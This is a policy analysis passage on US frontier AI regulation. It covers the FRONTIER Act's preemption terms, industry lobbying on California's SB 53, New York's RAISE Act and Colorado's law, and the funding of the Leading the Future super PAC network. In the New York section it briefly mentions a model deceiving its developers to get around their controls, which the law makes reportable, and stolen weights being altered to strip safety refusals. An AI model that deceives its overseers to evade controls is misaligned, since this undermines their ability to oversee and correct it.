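A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and for 90 days at a time under a final one. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. Developers would probably welcome this limit on who can restrict models, after a year in which federal decisions delayed an OpenAI model and made an Anthropic model unavailable.

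In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- audits and other outside checks on that work
- reports of safety incidents to government

These areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names all three laws as targets. Several savings clauses would let states continue to enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors from AI harms, and set rules for their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act.

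### Problems with the preemption clause

The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preempts state law on a narrower range of subjects, but has no expiry date. Public debate has not always reflected this change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised the bill's three-year preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to permanent preemption.

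Section 9 also covers far more companies than the rest of the bill. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, without the computing threshold used elsewhere in the bill. A company that trained a specialised biology model with a tenth of that computing power would have no federal duties under the bill, but a state could not require it to report dangerous incidents.

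The bill would also leave a gap in time between state and federal rules. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, but Section 9 does not delay preemption until then. If the president had signed the July text on January 1, 2027, New York could not have enforced the disclosure rules that take effect that day, and the first federal frameworks might not have appeared until January 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

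Courts would also have to interpret some of the act's vague wording. California could argue that SB 53 predates the act and so imposes no "new" obligations, although Trahan's summary would count against that reading. Judges would have to decide when a state law targets AI developers and when it only affects them incidentally. The White House's plans include a similar test, which depends on whether a law singles out AI systems. Just Security warned that courts would interpret that test in ways legislators might not have intended.

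Despite these problems, the bill won over several critics of the June draft. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. The general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought it was meaningfully better than the draft. On the political right, King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier risks.

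Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### The change to a federal floor

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By November 18, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But the November elections had given Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January, and Trahan no longer needed to offer the same terms.

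On November 19 Trahan published a new summary that replaced Section 9's ban with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

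A federal floor would protect the states' power to go further, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might give companies less time to report an incident but also define incidents more narrowly, so the government would receive fewer reports, but sooner. Illinois's audit law could remain in force for one company and be preempted for another if the comparison depends on each company's federal tier. Companies would probably litigate such questions for years, and a federal floor would give them much less uniformity than they have been asking for.

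Lawmakers do not seem to have taken up preemption in the last weeks of the old Congress. In late November they were again negotiating the annual defence bill, but the AI proposals they were circulating for it dealt with chip exports to China. Nobody on the December 1 panel predicted a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, expected some federal action but doubted it would go very far.

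### The argument over a patchwork of state laws

A company that offers one AI model across the country has to comply with every state's laws. Schruers argued on the panel that states may define the same product differently or impose conflicting requirements. Some online safety laws, for example, require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. Large companies can hire lawyers to work through such conflicts, but a small one may leave the state.

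The number of state bills lends some support to this worry. Legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast. Trade groups can oppose state bills one by one, but they often lose. CCIA testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said preemption gets harder as more states pass their own laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

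The case for a national standard is also democratic. If California, New York and Illinois set the rules for the whole country in practice, voters in the other 47 states live under laws written by officials they cannot vote out, whereas Congress answers to voters in every state. A pandemic or a large cyberattack would also cross state lines, and federal agencies know more about such threats than a state office could. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks of this kind.

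However, the FRONTIER Act would not settle the conflict that Schruers described, because his example concerns age verification, which the act's savings clauses would leave to the states. A law that displaced only rules on catastrophic risk would also presumably produce a small part of the $600 billion saving that CCIA estimated.

A frontier AI law in Utah would not have added much to the patchwork of state laws either. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, used the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's SB 53. A developer that already complied with SB 53 would have needed little more in Utah than a plan for protecting children who use chatbots.

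Fiefia argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Ordinary legal doctrine could then resolve any direct conflict between state and federal law. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether preemption or national rules should come first. Schruers said that industry wants a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. State legislators have good reason to ask for national rules before they give up their own, because the 2025 moratorium would have removed their laws without replacing them.

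### Where the companies stood

Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google kept pressing Washington to stop state regulation after the moratorium failed. Stopping it would have spared all three companies new reporting duties. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders back the same side through Chamber of Progress and Leading the Future. Most start-ups never train a model large enough to fall under the frontier laws, so a venture capital firm would probably gain more from broad preemption than from a clause limited to catastrophic risk.

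Anthropic has argued that any preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Jung (2026) presents this as a sign that the private sector is turning against preemption. But Anthropic was already on that side in 2025, and one company's position is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it markets itself as a careful developer and would lose little if its rivals also had to publish safety plans.

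Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. If he is right, the companies mind the content of the FRONTIER Act less than the prospect of states adding to it. In July, Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations, which did not include CCIA or any of these four companies.

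### Whether the executive route avoided a vote

The timing suggests that the White House prepared the executive order to bypass Congress. Reporters had already seen a draft in November 2025 that included the litigation task force and the funding threat, while Scalise was still trying to get preemption into the defence bill. When that attempt failed, the president could act within days, without any member of Congress having to take a position.

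The industry would almost certainly have lost another vote on a ten-year ban with no federal safety rules. A narrower proposal's chances are much harder to judge because neither chamber has voted on one. Preemption with real duties attached might have passed in 2026, when even some safety advocates saw merit in the FRONTIER Act.

However, the order could not override state AI laws, as a successful vote in Congress would have. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the president signed the order, and developers have had to comply with the law since then. The administration went back to Congress in March and again in June, which suggests it knew the order was not enough.

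The executive branch could put pressure on individual states. The Justice Department joined xAI in suing over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled. In Utah, the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader on February 12, 2026, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason, but a Republican legislature had an obvious motive to avoid a fight with a Republican president.

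Voters have few ways to respond to this kind of pressure. President Trump cannot run for another term, and the officials at the FTC and the Justice Department are not elected. The clearest electoral test so far came in June, when Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. There is no evidence that AI decided the race, but opposing the White House on the issue did not prevent him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

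## Lobbying on the state bills themselves: New York, California and Colorado

While Congress argued about overriding state AI laws, companies and investors also tried to change those laws in the state capitals, and they got much of what they wanted. California left audits and developer liability out of its law, New York removed a ban on releasing dangerous models, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. But Illinois brought audits back in 2026, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a leading trade group had asked him to veto.

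### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier safety bills. The first, SB 1047, would have legally required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version that also required outside audits from 2028.

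Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, partly to win over Anthropic. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. The changes removed the bill's only criminal penalty, for perjury, and some of the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties.

Other amendments made the bill more workable or stricter. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would have had to record their safety tests before deployment instead of before training, because they often cannot specify every test in advance. A state agency would also have written binding rules for auditors, instead of the guidance offered in the earlier draft.

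Most of the industry still objected. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports his objection that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

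Newsom then convened a panel of AI experts, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53. The new bill required companies to disclose their safety plans but did not make them liable for harm. Wiener ended one announcement of the bill with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The legislature weakened even this milder bill. One version required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold "to address opposition concerns".

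Two more rounds of amendments, on August 29 and September 5, 2025, cut the fines, limited which incidents companies have to report, and narrowed whistleblower protections. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final law covers only employees whose job involves handling the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies, and presumably engineers who discover a safety failure while working on something else.

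Voters can compare the drafts, but they cannot easily tell who asked for these changes. Wiener's communications director said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's staff would not say who had requested which edit, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The legislature also refused to release lawmakers' correspondence, which state law exempts from disclosure.

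The next table lists the companies' positions and their lobbying spending in California. The spending figures come from Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), and a dash marks a missing figure.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, before Newsom signed it | California lobbying, 2024 | California lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed | No public support | $10 million | Over $3.5 million |
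| OpenAI | Opposed | No public support; asked Newsom to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with other rules | Almost $140,000 | Over $155,000 |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported | – | Over $200,000 |
| Meta | Opposed | No public support | – | – |

Google's 2024 figure overstates its lobbying on AI, because the company was also fighting a bill that would have made it fund journalism. Google paid the trade group CCIA $7 million that year to lobby in California, according to CalMatters (2025). Both organisations have to report that payment, so adding their totals would count it twice.

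OpenAI and Anthropic spent very little by comparison. In 2025, each spent roughly a twentieth as much on lobbying in California as in Washington. An oil industry association spent more than $10.1 million on California lobbying in a single quarter of 2024. If lobbying produced the changes to SB 53, the two AI companies paid little for them. They may have had more influence as large employers that Newsom wanted to keep in the state, which lobbying reports would not show.

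### New York: how the RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. The state's governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can make her signature conditional on "chapter amendments", which legislators agree to pass the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul used nearly all of that time. In the second week of December, she proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported the proposal, citing two people who had read it.

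Legislators won some provisions back over the next ten days, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19 on condition that they pass the agreed rewrite. The table compares the June text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) with SB 53 and with the rewrite published by the New York State Senate.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's offer | RAISE Act as agreed in December 2025 |
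|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full set of duties | Over $100 million spent in total on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if it would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model | Report it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report it if it leads to death or injury | Report it if it leads to death or injury |
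| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State body that receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | March 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists yearly audits and whistleblower protections among the deletions. The bill that legislators passed in June contained neither, so the law firm may have used an earlier draft.

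The shorter deadline helps less than it seems to, because the rewrite also changed what counts as an incident. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could alter the model so that it no longer refuses to help build a biological weapon. Under the June bill, the developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, it has 72 hours to report a theft that has already led to someone's death or injury, when a warning is much less useful.

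The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the change turned an early warning system into documentation after the fact. This is right about theft but slightly overstated, because developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt.

The rewrite also limits what the public will learn. Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. From 2028 the new office will publish a yearly summary that combines incidents and omits company names. To learn whether a particular developer had a serious accident, voters will therefore have to rely on that developer or the press.

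Legislators did get several provisions that California's law lacks. Companies must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, whereas Hochul's offer would have let them wait until they were certain, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, without another vote in the legislature. Companies will presumably lobby that office too, and few voters follow the department's work.

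### Who lobbied Hochul, and what they asked for

Most of the organised opposition wanted a veto. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, backed a lobbying campaign for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The technology trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto.

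NetChoice wrote to Hochul five days after the vote. In the letter, *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) argued that a phrase like "unreasonable risk" was too vague for a technology with almost unlimited uses. He also compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, and said that forcing companies to describe possible harms might violate the First Amendment.

The carmaker comparison is weak because the June bill counted harm caused by another person against a developer only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable and the developer could have reasonably prevented the harm. Only the attorney general could sue. CCIA made a similar complaint and added that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers use to manage this risk. The text that passed has no such clause, though an earlier draft may have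 had one.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and universities, was worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It argued in its *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* that New York companies would have to pay for something they could otherwise get for free, or use outdated models. This is a better argument about small companies than the claim that the bill regulated them, since very few start-ups spend $100 million on training. Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the coalition spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on a month of advertisements that may have reached more than two million people.

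Other lobbyists asked for changes to the text. The public radio station WSHU (2025) reported that lobbyists for AI companies and the wider technology sector urged Hochul to remove the ban on releasing unsafe models because they considered it vague and a threat to innovation. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, wanted the bill to look more like California's law.

The biggest campaign that reporters have traced came from American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. It spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The money paid for lobbying contracts and digital ads, some of which gave voters a form letter to send to the governor. The group spent almost $60,000 on Google ads, which were shown more than six million times.

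Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

Hochul was also raising money for her re-election. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and backs Leading the Future, held a fundraiser for her, and so did Tech:NYC. Supporters of the bill raised money for her too. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, co-hosted an event in October that brought in almost $250,000. David Dayen, of *The American Prospect*, reported that his sources suspected Hochul had let the bill linger so she could collect from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations do not affect government decisions.

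The final law matches what Tech:NYC and the opponents of the release ban had asked for, but that does not prove their lobbying caused it. Hochul's first offer went further than Tech:NYC had in negotiations with legislators, where the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky. Hochul may have wanted to match SB 53 because another Democratic governor had already signed it and companies were preparing to follow it. Copying it would also have been a quick way to finish a bill with a deadline days away.

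Hochul may also have been afraid of the super PAC Leading the Future, which released its first ad attacking Bores in the same week as her offer. One person who had read the offer told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably scared her. This is an anonymous source's guess, but lobbying reports cannot capture this kind of deterrence.

Public opinion probably did more to prevent a veto than to protect the bill's text. Polls found that 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators about it were favourable. Hochul could still remove the release ban, sign the bill under the same name and call it a national standard, because few voters would have compared the two versions.

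### Whether the amendments fixed real defects

The June bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a developer could eventually have trained an equally capable model for, say, $60 million, and the law would not have covered it. The rewrite dropped the cost test and kept the computing threshold.

Hochul also had a point when she wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The June bill described a safety protocol in fairly general terms. The final law lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including risks from models the company uses only internally. The law also requires a public report with each new model, which the June bill did not.

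However, several deletions are hard to explain as repairs. If "unreasonable risk" was too vague, legislators could have defined it, for example using the danger thresholds that developers set for themselves. Without the ban, a company can find a serious danger in its own tests and still release the model if its framework allows it. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its framework. But the company can rewrite the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it may be able to weaken a promise shortly before having to keep it.

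The switch from computing costs to revenue creates a different gap. A company with a powerful model but few customers still has to publish a report with each model and tell the state about incidents. But under the agreed text, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, a research company thought to be doing large training runs without any revenue, as a developer that the June bill would have covered fully. Today's best-known developers all exceed the revenue threshold, so the gap matters mainly for newcomers and some foreign companies.

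The June bill also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation. Its sponsors had in mind companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way. The law that resulted is easier on Chinese developers, even though opponents had warned about losing to China. There is no sign that anyone lobbied for that result in particular.

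### Colorado: two years of delay

Colorado's AI Act dealt with automated decisions, so employers, lenders and hospitals, as well as AI companies, had reasons to oppose it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but told legislators that he had reservations and hoped they would revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025. At a special session that August, they postponed the start to June 30, 2026, which gave opponents another regular session to change it.

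xAI then sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the effort. No court had ruled by May 14, 2026, when Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The civil liberties group EPIC said the new statute removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

The lawsuits may have hurried legislators along, because defending a state law against the federal government is slow and expensive. But the governor had disliked the act since the day he signed it, and local businesses had spent two years asking for changes, so a similar replacement might well have passed without the lawsuits. Colorado is therefore weaker evidence of frontier developers' influence than New York is. It does show how delay can help a law's opponents. Companies never had to comply with the original act, so nobody found out whether it would have been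 as burdensome as they claimed.

### Bills that the industry did not stop

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits starting two years earlier than the ones California legislators removed from SB 53. Illinois adopted the requirement less than a year after opponents of audits won in California, and developers will now have to hire auditors whatever California does.

Connecticut's SB 5 became law despite opposition from the trade group CCIA. The group had asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reported. NetChoice had made much the same argument about the RAISE Act, which Hochul also did not veto. The argument seems to work better when a governor can rewrite a bill to match another state's law than when the governor can only sign or reject it.

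Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, withdrew the bill in 2026. Keith reports the withdrawal without giving a reason, but the White House's letter against the bill is the most likely one. HB 286 required little more of companies than SB 53 did, but a Republican sponsor in a Republican state had more to lose from the White House's opposition than Democrats in Illinois or Connecticut did.

Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to keep companies from choosing and paying friendly auditors. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. That request is fair because a compliance audit proves little about safety.

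### What company support shows

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final RAISE Act. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction" while repeating that the company preferred a federal standard. Tech:NYC also welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

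The New York law required little new from the companies that supported it. They already had to comply with SB 53, and the New York law added a shorter deadline, some paperwork and a share of the new office's costs. In the rewritten law's findings, New York's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Backing such a law shows that a company accepts some regulation, but not that it would accept a rule that could delay a product.

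Even so, under a law of this kind, a company that breaks its published framework risks a fine and a public lawsuit, whereas it could drop a voluntary promise if a competitor got ahead. A company that has praised two state laws will also find it harder to denounce all state regulation in Congress, although Lehane's statement left OpenAI room to keep asking for federal rules.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is somewhat better evidence of acceptance. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse the bill publicly, and it did so while Newsom could still veto it. But the company had lobbied on the bill, which did not make developers liable for harm and had lost its audit requirement by the time it reached Newsom. Anthropic also stood to gain from disclosure rules that bound its rivals.

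Bores distinguishes between developers and investors. He sent early drafts of the RAISE Act to the leading AI companies, and some gave him detailed comments. He told Transformer that venture capital groups in California declined to suggest edits and later paid for some of the loudest opposition. Bores sponsored the bill and is not neutral, but his account fits the public record. Andreessen Horowitz backed a campaign for a veto, while OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weaker law. Legislators can learn much more about how to improve a bill from a company's specific objections than from six million advertisements.

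OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further on outside checks, backing two California bills. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state. These bills would help build the auditing industry that legislators thought too young in 2025. But the first version of SB 813 also offered certified developers a legal defence in some lawsuits, so a company could have supported it for that protection alone. Support for a yearly audit with no such benefit, or for a ban like the one Hochul removed, would be better evidence of whether a developer accepts rules that might bind it.

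## Leading the Future: the pro-industry super PAC network

Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, with a claimed $100 million to influence elections. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Ron Conway, Perplexity and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Andreessen Horowitz also backed the much smaller campaign against the RAISE Act.

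Two political consultants run the network: Zac Moffatt, a veteran of Republican campaigns, and Josh Vlasto, who has long worked for Democrats. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles think Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, picked Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane gave advice at the start and is not currently involved.

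### How the money moves

The main committee raises the money and funds two other super PACs that do the advertising. Think Big works in Democratic races, and American Mission works in Republican ones. The main committee had made no independent expenditures by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 shows that it gave each of the two super PACs $5 million on December 15. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 shows another $5 million to each on February 24.

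The split is useful in a primary because an ad for a Democrat carries the name Think Big, and viewers don't see the name of Marc Andreessen, a staunch backer of President Trump's AI policies. To find out who paid, a voter would have to look up Think Big's filing, see that most of its money came from Leading the Future, and then check that committee's filing too, which few people do for a television ad.

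The main committee also gave $500,000 in October 2025 to Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs issue campaigns, and $3 million in March 2026 to American Mission Florida, a state committee. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto make all the decisions.

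The two filings list no payment from OpenAI, and Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. The difference matters because federal contractors are barred from giving to super PACs. OpenAI also said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had not donated to Build American AI. That may be true of direct gifts, but the couple had supplied half of the main committee's money by the time it sent the nonprofit $500,000.

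A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. It spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina. Transformer's tracker showed no donations to it as of December 1 because the fundraising figures ended on September 30. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, another campaign-finance tracker, attributes the committee to the same core backers.

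Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Delaware does not require companies to name their owners publicly, so listing such a company in a filing reveals little about who is behind it.

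### The donors

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm | $25 million | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm | $25 million | Leading the Future | February 11, 2026 |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big | October 21, 2025 |
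| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | American Mission | Second half of 2025 |
| Perplex AI | $100,000 | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 |

Four people gave about 99 per cent of this money. Leading the Future's first-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the second $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and attributes half to each founder. The report for 2025 treats the first $25 million the same way. News stories that credit the firm and those that credit its founders therefore describe the same gifts.

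Perplexity's gift came through a separate entity, Perplex AI. NOTUS reported Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts from the affiliates' filings. Lonsdale co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, and the boycott campaign QuitGPT claims in *Bleeding the Future* that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. Neither OpenAI nor Palantir is among these donors, and Lonsdale's gift is about a third of one per cent of the total.

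### Why the published totals differ

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | August 2025 | Launch claim, mostly pledges |
| $50.3 million | August to December 2025 | Received by the main committee, including $0.2 million in interest |
| $125 million | Second half of 2025 | The whole network's claim, probably gifts and pledges together |
| $140 million | By spring 2026 | Money the network described as committed |
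| $75.9 million | August 2025 to late 2026 | Given to the federal super PACs by the donors above |
| $37.3 million | Through November 2026 | Spent on ads and other independent expenditures in federal races |
| At least $54 million | Through November 2026 | Spent by the network, on a broader count |

When the network announced $100 million in funding, its main committee had received $25.1 million, all of it three days earlier. Most of the rest had presumably been pledged but not yet paid.

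In January 2026 the network claimed that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. But the super PACs' filings show only $50.85 million in donations, and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put their combined cash at $49.6 million. If the network's claims were accurate, Build American AI probably held the other $20 million or so in cash.

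That still leaves more than $50 million of the claim unexplained. Two pledges would nearly fill the gap. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February, and the Brockmans had pledged another $25 million for 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. The network has not published a breakdown, so this explanation is a guess, but $125 million is clearly too high a figure for what its super PACs had received.

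The later figure of $140 million in commitments also suggests that the earlier $125 million included pledges. If it had consisted only of completed gifts, February's $25 million would have raised the total to $150 million. Some of February's money had therefore probably already been counted as a pledge.

Citation Needed reports that the network raised $80.8 million over the full election cycle, but this appears to count a $5 million transfer from the main committee to Think Big as new money. It puts spending at $37.3 million across 50 federal races. NDTV Profit reports spending of at least $54 million, which probably includes state races, issue ads and overheads.

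### The model: Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry had tried this approach two years earlier. Its super PAC network, Fairshake, spent about $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. Brown lost. The spending was also a warning to other lawmakers that they could lose their seats if they opposed the industry.

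The day after Leading the Future launched, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) noted its resemblance to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. Leading the Future adopted Fairshake's division into Democratic and Republican arms and shares a strategist with it. It also copied Fairshake's approach to advertising. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that crypto's 2024 ads mostly avoided crypto, and that Leading the Future's ads discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI.

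It is hard to tell how much the crypto money contributed to Brown's defeat. Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, and Trump won the state easily on the same day. But the spending could deter other senators even if it did not decide the race.

Leading the Future has spent far less on attacking candidates than on supporting them. Nearly all its negative spending, $8.2 million, targeted Alex Bores, while the other $29.1 million of its independent expenditures supported candidates. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, still accuses the network of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The spending against Bores is consistent with her accusation, since he had sponsored the RAISE Act and one expensive campaign could be enough to intimidate other lawmakers.

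AI is also a harder subject for this strategy than crypto was. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded the rival Public First network, told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so the industry cannot count on a complacent public. Carson has an interest in saying so, but polling supports him. The Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of Americans worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

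### The first primaries: Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

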